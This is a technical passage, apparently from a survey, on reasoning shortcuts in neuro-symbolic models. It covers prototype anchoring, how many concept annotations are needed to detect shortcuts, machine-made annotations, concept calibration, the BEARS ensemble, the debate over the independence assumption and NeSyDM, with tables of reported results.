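For the plain network and CLIP, the noise from extracting concepts after training also affects collapse, but it is unclear in which direction. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest in the main text that the noise partly explains why these two models collapse so little, but they warn in the appendix that the extraction can make collapse look worse than it is.

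### Newer models on the same tasks

Models from 2025 and 2026 do far better on the two puzzle tasks. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) gave neuro-symbolic predictors a *prototype* for each concept, the average of the network's internal representations of a few annotated examples. The extractor assigns an image to the concept with the nearest prototype. One annotated image per concept was enough on MNAdd-EvenOdd and Kand-Logic. On BDD-OIA, they annotated 126 frames. As a control, they trained ordinary extractors on the same annotated examples before the usual training on labels. For the two puzzle tasks, they added more than 150 altered copies of these examples to the control's training. The table gives the concept F1 of DeepProbLog in each version.

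| Version of DeepProbLog | MNAdd-EvenOdd | Kand-Logic | BDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Pretrained on the annotated examples | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| With prototypes | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.16 |

On Kand-Logic, the annotated examples account for nearly all of the improvement, however the model uses them. On MNAdd-EvenOdd, the prototypes themselves make a large difference. Neither method solves BDD-OIA. Prototypes doubled the concept F1 there, but only to 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35 in the same comparison, but with F1 still so low, much of that fall must come from a wider variety of wrong predictions.

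*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) also uses prototypes built from one annotated image per concept. Its method, Soft-PNet, stores a list of concept combinations that satisfy the rules and trains the extractor towards those that best match the prototypes. It reached a concept F1 of 0.96 on MNAdd-EvenOdd and 0.79 on Kand-Logic. The test set for the first task pairs one even digit with one odd digit, a combination that never occurs in training, so the label score is informative too. The model classified 96.4% of single digits correctly and got 93.0% of the sums right. This matches the rate expected if a sum is right only when both digits are (0.964² ≈ 0.93), which suggests that few correct sums came from wrong digits.

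In another test, the model must classify a small Sudoku grid of handwritten digits as valid or invalid. An older method without prototypes classified 76% of the grids correctly but read only 32% of the digits correctly. The rules of Sudoku don't depend on the digits' values, so a valid grid stays valid under any of the 24 ways to exchange the digits 1 to 4. Soft-PNet, with its four annotated digits, read 98.6% of the digits correctly.

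Scores for the same method can differ a lot between papers. Andolfi and Giunchiglia report a concept F1 of 0.98 on MNAdd-EvenOdd for the Semantic Loss with prototypes. When Galván-López and colleagues ran this combination, they got 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.20, which they attribute to shortcuts in some seeds. Logic Tensor Networks had a collapse of 0.00 on Kand-Logic in the rsbench study and 0.64 in Andolfi and Giunchiglia's experiments. DeepProbLog's concept F1 on BDD-OIA was 34% in the BEARS experiments, four times the figure in the table above. A comparison between two methods is much more reliable when the same researchers ran both, and the scores of individual seeds are more informative than an average that may mix successes with complete failures.

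Song and Hoehndorf (2026) provide the most recent comparison on real driving images, in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*. They reduced BDD-OIA to six concepts and a single choice between stopping and driving forward. Their method adds expert statements about how concepts relate to each other, and makes combinations that violate these statements less likely but still possible. They ran every method with ten seeds.

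| Method | Label accuracy | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prior, without one term of its training objective | 0.766 | 0.113 |
| Ensemble of three extractors (bears) | 0.767 | 0.291 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.766 | 0.309 |
| Soft prior | 0.768 | 0.362 |
| Training on all concept annotations | 0.770 | 0.456 |

Concept F1 differs by a factor of four between the first and last rows, while label accuracy differs by less than half a percentage point. Label accuracy has standard deviations of up to 0.004, so nobody could have identified the better concepts from it.

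The last row shows that reasoning shortcuts don't explain every wrong concept. Even an extractor trained directly on the concept annotations reached only 0.456, so most of the gap between 0.362 and a perfect score has other causes. The images may be too hard for the network, which worked from fixed features computed in advance, or the annotations may be inconsistent.

A model can have two sets of predicted concepts. The first comes straight from the extractor. The second is the most probable combination of concepts given the model's predicted label, the rules and the expert statements. On ordinary digit addition, Song and Hoehndorf's method had a concept F1 of 0.498 for the first set and 0.915 for the second. The second set benefits from an expert statement about the order of the two digits, which the researchers had built into the data and which the sum alone does not reveal. This set may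 be the relevant one for explaining the model's current answer. An engineer who wants to reuse the extractor under new rules should score the first set, because only the extractor carries over.

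## How many annotations are needed, and where they come from

Seven annotated frames are usually enough to detect the swapped solution, because it gets half of all frames wrong. Detecting a shortcut that affects only rare inputs can take hundreds or thousands.

### Sample sizes for detection

Suppose a shortcut gives wrong concepts on a share e of inputs, and an evaluator annotates n inputs chosen at random. Each of them has probability 1 − e of showing nothing wrong, so the probability that the whole sample misses the shortcut is

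(1 − e)ⁿ

To detect the shortcut with 99% probability, the evaluator needs (1 − e)^n to be at most 0.01, so n must be at least ln 0.01 / ln(1 − e).

| Share of inputs with wrong concepts | Example | Inputs for 95% detection | Inputs for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Swapped solution | 5 | 7 |
| 30% | Merged solution | 9 | 13 |
| 10% | Swapped solution on the quiet road | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | A confusion about a rare object | 299 | 459 |
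| 0.1% | A confusion about a very rare object | 2,995 | 4,603 |

When the error share e is small, the numbers are close to 3/e and 4.6/e. By the same formula, if 300 random frames show no wrong concept, the evaluator can rule out an error share above 1% with 95% confidence, but not a share of 0.5%.

The calculation assumes independent inputs. At 30 frames per second, 459 consecutive frames are about 15 seconds of video and may all show the same junction, so the evaluator should take the frames from different clips.

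It also counts a single mismatch as a detection, which is too strict in practice. An extractor with the intended concepts might still misread 10% of frames because of glare or distance, and it would then have a 52% chance of misreading at least one of seven frames. A better test is to annotate 20 frames and accept the extractor if it reads at least 15 correctly. The extractor with 10% errors has about a 99% chance of passing, and the swapped solution has about a 2% chance.

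### Using labels to choose the inputs

Random sampling wastes most of the annotation effort when informative inputs are rare. On the quiet road, 90 of 100 frames show neither object, and the swapped solution labels all 90 correctly.

The existing labels can reduce the number of annotations needed. Without label noise, "go" follows only from "neither", so an extractor that leads to the right label on a "go" frame must have read it correctly. Only the "stop" frames need annotation. In the original mix of 100 frames, the swapped solution misreads 50 of the 60 "stop" frames, so annotating three random "stop" frames exposes it with more than 99% probability. On the quiet road, it misreads every "stop" frame, so one annotation is enough instead of 44.

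The same approach works for any task in which some labels are consistent with more concept combinations than others. The evaluator then has to weight each label's result by its share of the frames to recover the overall accuracy. For the swapped solution, one sixth of the "stop" frames and all the "go" frames are correct, which gives 0.6 × 1/6 + 0.4 × 1 = 50%.

Choosing which inputs to annotate based on the model's predictions is less reliable. Annotating every frame in which the model predicts a stop sign reveals its false alarms but not the signs it missed, which are in the other frames. An evaluator can also choose frames where the model's concept predictions have low confidence, but this won't find shortcuts that produce high-confidence predictions.

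### The fewest annotations that could settle the concepts

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* asks how few annotations could single out the intended mapping among all those that satisfy the rules. In each query, a person supplies the correct reading of one value, for example by identifying the digit in an image. If there are r possible readings, one answer can separate the candidates into at most r groups, and q answers into at most r^q. With k shortcuts besides the intended mapping, the number of queries is therefore at least

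log_r(k + 1), rounded up.

At most, the person has to supply the reading of every value on which the candidates disagree.

The earlier example with the digits 0 to 3 had eight one-to-one candidates. The lower limit is log₄ 8 = 1.5, which rounds up to two queries, the same as the number of readings the repair algorithm had to fix. The upper limit is four, but even a poor choice of queries takes only three. Asking about 3 after 0 adds no information, because the two readings must add up to 3, but a third query about 1 or 2 determines the remaining readings.

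The stopping rule is a less favourable case. It allows 27 remappings, and each query can return one of four readings, so at least three queries are necessary (log₄ 27 is about 2.4). Three are also enough, because only three combinations are ambiguous. An evaluator could therefore identify the remapping a model follows by checking one frame with only a red light, one with only a pedestrian and one with both.

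This works only if the model fits the labels perfectly and treats all frames with the same concepts the same way. A trained extractor may recognise pedestrians by day but confuse them with lights at night. The query limits measure how ambiguous the rules are, so an evaluator still needs a larger sample to measure how a particular network behaves.

### Why training annotations cannot be the test

Annotations can also be used in training to rule out shortcuts, but high scores on the same annotations are then weak evidence that the model learned the intended concepts. Suppose someone annotates all 30 frames with a lone red light and trains the extractor on them. The merged solution never reports a pedestrian, but it reads a lone red light correctly, so it would score 100% on those 30 frames and on new frames with a lone red light.

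The test therefore needs new images, including some that show concept combinations nobody annotated for training. According to Marconato and colleagues, ruling out every shortcut through annotation requires, in the worst case, annotating every possible combination, about two million for the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA. A less flexible extractor needs fewer annotations. For example, if a network processes each digit image separately, what it learns from an annotated 4 applies to every pair that contains a 4.

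Even with enough annotations, training may not make full use of them. The addition task MNAdd-EvenOdd never pairs an even digit with an odd one. If the same network reads both images, one annotated even digit and one annotated odd digit should be enough, because the sums then determine the other digits. Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated every training image of a 4 or a 9, but the concept F1 was still only 0.01 for DeepProbLog, 0.12 for Logic Tensor Networks and 0.22 for the Semantic Loss.

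A model that read only the two annotated digits correctly would score an F1 of up to 0.20, so none of the models learned much about the other eight. They cannot have fitted both the sums and the annotations perfectly, because only the intended reading does that. Adding a term that encourages a model to use all concept values equally often raised the F1 to 0.96 for DeepProbLog and 0.98 for Logic Tensor Networks, but only to 0.31 for the Semantic Loss. Training can therefore fall far short of the intended concepts even with a number of annotations that should be sufficient.

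### Anchoring concepts with a few examples

The prototypes from the previous section are a way to get more out of a few annotations. They are averages of *embeddings*, the lists of numbers into which the network turns images. If d(c) is the distance from a new image to the prototype of concept c, the model assigns the probability

p(c) = exp(−d(c)²) / Σ exp(−d(c′)²)

where the sum runs over all the alternatives c′. With two alternatives at squared distances of 1 and 3, the nearer one gets a probability of 0.88. During training on labels, a wrong label still moves the image's embedding, but the size of the move towards or away from each prototype depends on how close the image already is to it. An image that resembles the annotated 4 is therefore harder to turn into a 9 just because the sum would fit.

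Andolfi and Giunchiglia used ten annotated images for MNAdd-EvenOdd and nine for Kand-Logic, the task about patterns of coloured shapes. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, annotating one example of each concept value removes as many shortcuts as annotating every image where that value occurs.

The most demanding assumption is *separability*, which requires all images that show the same concept value to lie closest to the same prototype, and images of different values to lie closest to different prototypes. A prototype may have the wrong name, because the annotated example corrects it. But if some 4s lie near one prototype and others near another, a single annotated 4 doesn't determine how the model classifies the other 4s.

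Handwritten digits form such clusters fairly easily. A pedestrian may cover only a small part of a dashcam frame, so two frames of the same street can look much more alike than two frames with pedestrians. This may be why the concept F1 on BDD-OIA stayed so low even with prototypes. Marconato and colleagues also name clustering as the method's main limitation.

The method also depends on having an example of every value. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog's concept F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept value had no example and to 0.42 when two had none.

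The number of annotations needed can also grow with the rest of the training set. On BDD-OIA, Andolfi and Giunchiglia kept the annotated frames the same and added frames that had only labels. The concept F1 of an ordinary DeepProbLog model fell and its collapse rose. The version with prototypes changed little.

Galván-López and colleagues trained Soft-PNet, their prototype method from September 2026, on a few annotated images, altered copies of these, and a larger set with labels only. The larger set had 6,720 digit pairs for MNAdd-EvenOdd, 300 boards for the small Sudoku task and 3,000 scenes for Kand-Logic. When they removed the prototypes' guidance on Sudoku, the F1 for classifying boards fell from 88% to 32%, but digit accuracy fell only from 98.6% to 90.0%.

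These figures are consistent, because the model must read all 16 digits correctly to recognise a valid board. With 90% accuracy on each digit, the chance of this is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19%. The 90% accuracy also shows that the reduced version still got information from the annotated images somehow. Without them, it could only guess which digit was which, and would be right about 25% of the time.

### Annotations made by other models

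A vision-language model can annotate thousands of images at little cost. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares the annotations of three such models with reference annotations on three datasets. CLIP scores how well an image matches a description, Grounding DINO locates objects described in words, and LLaVA answers questions about an image. Precision is the share of reported concepts that are really present, and recall is the share of present concepts that the model reports. The table shows precision, then recall, averaged over the concepts.

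| Annotating model | Rendered 3D shapes, 42 concepts | Celebrity faces, 39 concepts | Birds, 112 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The worst results are for colours and simple shapes, which people would find easiest. Debole and colleagues suggest this is because the rendered images are too unlike the photographs these models trained on. The bird figures depend on the quality of the reference annotations. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the usual species-level annotations match the records for individual images only about 82% of the time.

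These annotating models are small and old by current standards, so the figures are a poor guide to newer models' error rates. *VIGOR* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models give correct visual reasons, used GPT-5.4 to search each image for visible concepts that the existing annotations lacked, choosing from a vocabulary of 3,011. Anyone using such annotations as a reference should first measure their error rate on the same type of image.

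### What annotation errors do to a score

If 10% of the annotations for a yes-or-no concept are wrong, a perfect extractor agrees with only 90% of them. More generally, if the annotation errors are unrelated to the extractor's errors and affect a share a of the annotations, then

agreement = a + (1 − 2a) × accuracy

With a = 0.1, the merged solution's accuracy of 70% on pedestrians becomes an agreement of 66%, and the swapped solution's 50% stays at 50%. The extractors stay in the same order, and anyone who knows a can calculate the accuracy from the agreement. But the differences shrink by a fifth, so detecting them takes roughly one and a half times as many annotations.

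Annotation errors lower F1 much more when a concept is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 frames contain a stop sign, and the annotations are wrong for 10% of frames with a sign and 10% of frames without one. They record a sign in 45 of the 50 frames that have one and in 95 of the 950 that don't. A perfect extractor has 45 true positives, 5 apparent false positives and 95 apparent false negatives, so its F1 is 90 / 190 = 0.47.

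All this assumes that the two kinds of error are unrelated. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) study concept extractors trained on machine-made annotations and find that the pattern of the errors matters more than their number. Random mistakes can cancel out over many images, but the extractor learns consistent ones along with the concept, for example when the annotating model always reports "sky" and "clouds" together.

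Consistent mistakes in test annotations can give the wrong extractor a higher score. If an annotating model labels brake lights as red traffic lights, an extractor that makes the same mistake agrees with it perfectly, while one that learned the intended concept scores lower. If 10% of the annotations are wrong and the pattern of errors is unknown, 90% agreement is compatible with any true accuracy from 80% to 100%.

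### Adding a few human annotations

In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) combine a vision model with a few human annotations. They reason that the model's embeddings can place similar images close together even when its answers are wrong, so they keep the embeddings and discard the answers. They then extend the human annotations to the other images with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical method that estimates unknown values from nearby known ones. They started with 40 random annotated images and added 60 in each of five rounds, for a total of 340. In each round, they requested annotations for the concepts whose estimates were least certain.

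The table shows concept F1. The machine-annotated column gives the best score among three models that learned from CLIP or Grounding DINO without human annotations. The hybrid column uses CLIP's embeddings.

| Dataset | Share of training images annotated by people | Machine-annotated | Ordinary bottleneck model, 340 images | Hybrid, 340 images | Ordinary bottleneck model, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
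| 3D shapes | 0.71% | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Celebrity faces | 1.4% | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 4.8% | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Birds | 7.0% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The hybrid beats the machine-annotated models on every dataset, but by only 0.03 on birds. For the 3D shapes, the best machine-annotated model had a label F1 of 0.96, which did not show that its concept F1 was only 0.57. The skin lesion result of 0.42 may be worse than it looks, because a model that always answers "absent" could score up to about 0.47 if this F1 averages "present" and "absent".

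Much of the improvement on faces and skin lesions seems to come from starting with a good embedding rather than from the Gaussian process. With embeddings from another vision model, DINO, a linear classifier trained on the human annotations did as well as the hybrid on both.

An F1 of 0.69 on faces is still too low to use the hybrid's output as the reference in a test. The 340 human annotations could be the reference instead if the evaluator kept them out of training. As a random sample, they would have a 99% chance of exposing a shortcut that affects 1.4% of inputs.

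People can also check only the machine annotations that are most doubtful. *Human-Corrected Labels Learning* (2025) uses several vision-language models to annotate each image, and people correct only the annotations on which the models disagree. Suppose two models are each wrong about a yes-or-no concept in 10% of images, independently of each other. They disagree on 18% of the images, and after people correct these, only 1% of the annotations are wrong. If both models make the same mistakes, they never disagree, so the error rate stays at 10%.

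An evaluator can apply this to the extractor under test. Suppose a vision-language model annotates 10,000 frames and the extractor's output differs from its annotations on 600 of them. People check those 600, plus a random 300 of the frames where the two agree. If they find no shared mistakes in the 300, they can be 95% confident that such mistakes affect fewer than 1% of the frames where the two agree. A shortcut that affects 0.1% of inputs would affect about ten of the 10,000 frames, and if the vision-language model labels these correctly, all ten are among the 600. A random sample of 900 frames would miss the shortcut 41% of the time.

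## Confidence and disagreement about concepts

The concept scores so far treat each prediction as a yes or no, but an extractor usually also gives a probability. If it gave "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.5 each, users would at least know not to rely on either. The swapped solution predicts the wrong concepts with certainty, so users get no such warning.

### Calibration on concepts

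Expected calibration error is computed for concepts as it is for labels, except that concept annotations determine which predictions count as correct. If the three extractors in the running example give probability 1 to every concept value they predict, all predictions fall into one bin, and the error is 1 minus the accuracy.

| Calibration error | Intended solution | Swapped solution | Merged solution |
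|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red light | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Pedestrian | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Checking calibration requires annotations, which can also be used to compute concept accuracy. Calibration adds information about whether users could tell reliable predictions from unreliable ones.

A low concept calibration error doesn't mean that the concepts are good. An extractor that ignores the image and always assigns a probability of 0.4 to a red light and 0.3 to a pedestrian has an error of 0, because 40% of frames contain a red light and 30% contain a pedestrian.

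### Comparing models without annotations

Entropy measures uncertainty from the probabilities alone. For a yes-or-no concept with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The entropy is 0 when the model is certain and 0.69 when p is 0.5. All three extractors have an entropy of 0, so the entropy of a single model cannot reveal the swap.

An evaluator can learn more by training several models from different starting points, keeping those with high label accuracy and comparing their concept predictions on the same images. If two models' predictions of a concept differ on an image, at least one is wrong. If they differ on a share d of the images, at least one model has an error rate of d/2 or more. For example, the intended and swapped solutions differ about pedestrians in 50 of the 100 frames. Even without annotations, the evaluator would know that at least one of them is wrong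 about pedestrians in 25 or more frames, but not which one.

Some disagreement is normal. Two models that each misread 5% of images independently will differ on about 9.5% of them.

Agreement between models doesn't show that they learned the intended concepts, because they may all have found the same shortcut. In an experiment from *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025), 20 models learned to say whether two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, were different. All 20 got the labels right, but 11 read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. Five of these models picked at random would all agree on the digits only about 4% of the time, but in nearly four out of five of those cases they would agree on the shortcut.

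An average probability near 0.5 can occur because models disagree or because each model is uncertain, and comparing their separate predictions can show which. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives an example from a dataset of bird photographs. For one image, five detectors gave the concept "grey legs" probabilities of 0.02, 0.59, 0.97, 0.03 and 0.99. The average, 0.52, has an entropy of 0.69, but the five separate entropies average only 0.22. The difference of 0.47 measures the disagreement. If all five detectors had given 0.52, perhaps because the legs were in shadow, the difference would be 0.

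In that ensemble, disagreement about the label was also informative, and its rank correlation with correct answers was about −0.47. It would not help with the intended and swapped solutions, because they always predict the same label.

### How bears pushes models apart

Since new starting points don't guarantee new concepts, the method in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* rewards disagreement directly. It trains the members of an ensemble one after another. Member number t maximises

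log-likelihood of the labels + γ₁ × KL(pₜ ‖ average) + γ₂ × H(pₜ)

Here pₜ is the new member's distribution over concept combinations, and the average covers this member and all earlier ones. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and γ₁ and γ₂ are weights. The divergence is 0 if the new member makes the same prediction as the others. It reaches its maximum, ln t, if the new member puts all its probability on a combination that the others give zero probability.

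Suppose the first member is the swapped solution. The intended solution reads 50 of the 100 frames differently and gains ln 2 on each, an average of 0.35 over all frames. An extractor that reads lone objects correctly but reports only a red light when both are present differs from the swapped solution on all 60 "stop" frames, for an average gain of 0.42. In this case the term favours another shortcut over the correct concepts, because it rewards variety regardless of whether the concepts are correct.

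After training, bears averages the members' distributions over whole combinations of concepts. This preserves label accuracy because if every member's distribution leads to the right label, their average does too. Averaging each concept separately and then treating the concepts as independent could lower label accuracy. For example, a frame split evenly between "red light only" and "pedestrian only" would get "stop" with probability 0.75 instead of 1. *Moose* (2026), which adapts bears to a different logic, does average each concept separately. This shows which concepts are uncertain, but not which combinations the members predicted.

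The right amount of doubt depends on how many readings the labels allow. If the optimal remappings give a combination r different readings, its entropy can be at most ln r. In the running example, "neither" has one possible reading, so its entropy must be 0. Each of the three "stop" combinations has three possible readings, so its entropy can reach ln 3, about 1.10. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* describes an even spread over the possible readings as the goal, because the data give no reason to prefer one.

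The BEARS paper proves that an ensemble never needs more members than there are optimal remappings to reach the highest overall entropy. The running example has 27 optimal remappings, but three members would be enough. One could read the "stop" combinations correctly while the other two rotated them in opposite directions.

### Results on digits and driving scenes

The researchers compared bears with four general methods for reducing overconfidence. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random neurons and averages the results. The Laplace approximation averages over small changes to the trained weights. Probabilistic concept bottleneck models predict a normal distribution for each concept. Deep ensembles average several networks, but the term that keeps them diverse doesn't depend on the rules. The researchers used five random seeds for every result.

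On BDD-OIA, where the ensemble had 20 members, the researchers tested only DeepProbLog. F1 is the macro average.

| Method | Label F1 | Concept F1 | Label calibration error | Concept calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| with dropout | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.83 |
| with Laplace | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| with probabilistic bottleneck | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
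| with deep ensemble | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| with bears | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.58 |

The label F1 fell slightly with bears, since real members don't fit the labels perfectly and the diversity term competes with that fit.

For the digit tasks, the paper reports accuracy instead of F1. On MNIST-Half, the small addition task with the digits 0 to 4, the four general methods left DeepProbLog's concept calibration error between 0.64 and 0.69, while bears reduced it to 0.37. Concept accuracy stayed at 43%. On sums that never occurred in training, label accuracy was 6% with or without bears, but the label calibration error fell from 0.92 to 0.39 because the ensemble's predictions were much less confident.

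MNIST-Even-Odd, the task with separate even and odd sums, shows the same pattern.

| Predictor | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy | Label calibration error | Concept calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| DeepProbLog with bears | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Semantic Loss | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.82 |
| Semantic Loss with bears | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
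| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Logic Tensor Networks with bears | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The absolute calibration errors should be treated with some caution. A model that is certain of everything and reads 43% of digits correctly should have an error of 0.57, but the paper reports 0.69 for DeepProbLog on MNIST-Half. On BDD-OIA, it reports an overall error of 0.58 for bears, but errors of only 0.14, 0.10 and 0.02 for the three groups that make up the 21 concepts. The researchers may have computed some of these figures differently. Comparisons between methods within a column should be safer.

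The ensemble can also be uncertain about unambiguous concepts. On MNIST-Half, bears was uncertain about every digit except 0, even though the sums also determine how 1 must be read. The paper's main text describes 1 as ambiguous, but its appendix lists it as unaffected.

The result also depends on the weights γ₁ and γ₂. If they are too small, the members tend to converge on the same shortcut, and if they are too large, the members differ but fit the labels poorly. Training time grows with the number of members. On MNIST-Half, training the fifth member took more than six times as long per batch as training an ordinary DeepProbLog model.

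### Why independent concepts cannot express the doubt

Most neuro-symbolic predictors give each concept its own probability and treat the concepts as independent given the image. This keeps the computation manageable but limits the kinds of uncertainty a model can represent.

In the XOR task, the label "different" fits both 01 and 10, so an undecided model should give each pair a probability of 0.5. If the model predicts the two digits independently, being undecided means giving 0 and 1 equal probability for each digit. All four pairs then have a probability of 0.25, including 00 and 11, which don't fit the label. This lowers the probability of the correct label to 0.5, so training pushes the model towards full confidence in either 01 or 10.

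*On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2024) gives the general condition. A model that treats concepts as independent can satisfy a rule with certainty only if the concepts it is certain about guarantee the rule, whatever the others are. In the running example, a red light guarantees "stop", so a model that is certain the light is red can be unsure whether there is also a pedestrian. It can divide its probability between "red light only" and "both", but not between "red light only" and "pedestrian only", the uncertainty that would reveal the swap.

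A bears ensemble avoids this limit even if every member treats the concepts as independent, because the concepts can be dependent in the average of the members' distributions.

### The dispute about independence

The 2024 paper illustrates its argument with a traffic light whose red and green lamps are never on together. In *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) attribute the overconfidence in this example to how the loss was applied. The model was trained only on images that satisfy the rule, while the original Semantic Loss also uses images that violate it.

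Faronius and Dos Martires represented each lamp by an image of a 1 for "on" or a 0 for "off". When trained on pairs that satisfied the rule and pairs that violated it, a DeepProbLog model that treated the lamps as independent learned to read all four combinations correctly. Without the violations, it read every pair as "both off". They also tried a network with one output for each combination, which makes no independence assumption. It put most of its probability on the same permitted combination for every pair that satisfied the rule.

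They also argue that independence doesn't limit what a language like DeepProbLog can express. A programmer can add a hidden variable, such as a coin flip that decides between the readings 01 and 10.

In their 2025 reply, van Krieken and colleagues point out that the traffic-light task has no shortcuts once the violations are included. Only a pair of 1s breaks the rule, so the labels identify the 1s and then the 0s. Learning this task shows that independence can work when the labels determine the concepts, but the task cannot test whether a model is uncertain when they don't. Van Krieken and colleagues accept the point about hidden variables but note that benchmark programs normally don't include them.

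The reply compares three kinds of model on both tasks. The independent model gives each digit its own probability, the joint model has one output for each pair, and the autoregressive model predicts the second digit using its own prediction of the first. The "even" loss trains the model to spread its probability equally over all pairs that fit the label.

| Model and loss | Traffic light: concept accuracy | Traffic light: concept calibration error | XOR: concept accuracy | XOR: concept calibration error |
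|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, standard | 99.9% | 0.00 | 45.0% | 0.55 |
| Independent, even | 46.3% | 0.30 | 46.3% | 0.29 |
| Joint, standard | 69.3% | 0.30 | 53.6% | 0.45 |
| Joint, even | 75.7% | 0.01 | 45.6% | 0.07 |
| Autoregressive, standard | 99.9% | 0.00 | 45.0% | 0.55 |
| Autoregressive, even | 88.8% | 0.15 | 51.0% | 0.10 |

Label accuracy was above 99% in every case except for the independent model with the even loss, which reached 71% and 51%. The independent model's 45% on XOR averages runs near 0% and runs near 100%.

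Faronius and Dos Martires are right that assuming independence does no harm on the traffic light task, but it does prevent justified doubt on XOR, as van Krieken and colleagues argue. Dropping the assumption is not enough, since the autoregressive model with the standard loss is just as overconfident. The even loss fixes the overconfidence but creates needless doubt on the traffic light task, because it also spreads probability over pairs that other training examples rule out.

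### A single model with the doubt built in

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) describes NeSyDM, a method that needs only one extractor. It starts with all concepts hidden and reveals them in steps, taking into account those already revealed. In the XOR task, it can reveal the first digit as 0 or 1 with equal probability and then the second as the opposite, so repeated runs produce 01 and 10 but never 00 or 11. Within each step, the model still treats the concepts as independent, so it can reuse existing methods for computing with the rules.

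The model's training objective has three terms, which reward it for restoring hidden concepts, predicting the label from partly hidden concepts, and keeping the entropy of the concepts high. There are no true concepts to restore, so the model draws combinations of concepts that fit the label and uses those instead. To make a prediction, it draws many combinations, applies the rules to each and outputs the most common label.

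Van Krieken and colleagues tested two versions, one that computes the entropy without the label and one that computes it given the label. The table shows averages over ten seeds.

| Task and score | DeepProbLog | DeepProbLog with bears | NeSyDM, without label | NeSyDM, given label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half: label accuracy | 98.2% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| MNIST-Half: concept accuracy | 42.8% | 43.3% | 79.4% | 71.2% |
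| MNIST-Half: concept calibration error | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| MNIST-Half: label accuracy on new sums | 5.8% | 6.3% | 10.9% | 28.3% |
| Even-Odd: label accuracy | 70.8% | 92.0% | 97.5% | 98.3% |
| Even-Odd: concept accuracy | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 20.3% |
| Even-Odd: concept calibration error | 0.81 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| BDD-OIA: label F1 | 0.637 | 0.608 | 0.617 | – |
| BDD-OIA: concept F1 | 0.104 | 0.193 | 0.185 | – |
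| BDD-OIA: concept calibration error | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.19 | – |

On MNIST-Even-Odd, the version given the label has almost perfect concept calibration, with appropriately low confidence, but it identifies only 20% of digits correctly. That is hardly better than choosing at random among the six values the sums allow for each digit, which would give about 17%.

On MNIST-Half, the labels determine about 43% of the digits and allow three readings of each of the others, so choosing among those readings at random would give about 62% accuracy. Both versions of NeSyDM do better. The labels contain no evidence for the intended reading over the other two, so the extra accuracy must come from luck or from the network's own tendencies.

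Marconato and colleagues write in their overview that NeSyDM matches or improves on bears in calibration. This holds for the better version of NeSyDM on the digit tasks, but bears was slightly ahead in both concept scores on BDD-OIA. NeSyDM doesn't require choosing an ensemble size, although its developers found the weights of its three terms critical. It is a single model with no ensemble members to compare, so its entropy alone doesn't show whether uncertainty about a pedestrian comes from glare or from labels that allow two readings.

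### Using doubt to choose annotations

Suppose an ambulance uses an equal mixture of the intended and swapped solutions. In each of the 50 frames with a single object, the probability of a pedestrian is 0.5. If the ambulance stops whenever this probability exceeds 0.1, it stops in all 60 frames that show an object. It never endangers a pedestrian, but it stops at all 30 lone red lights, which the emergency rule was supposed to let it pass. The mixture shows that the labels don't determine which solution is correct, and only information from outside the labels can.

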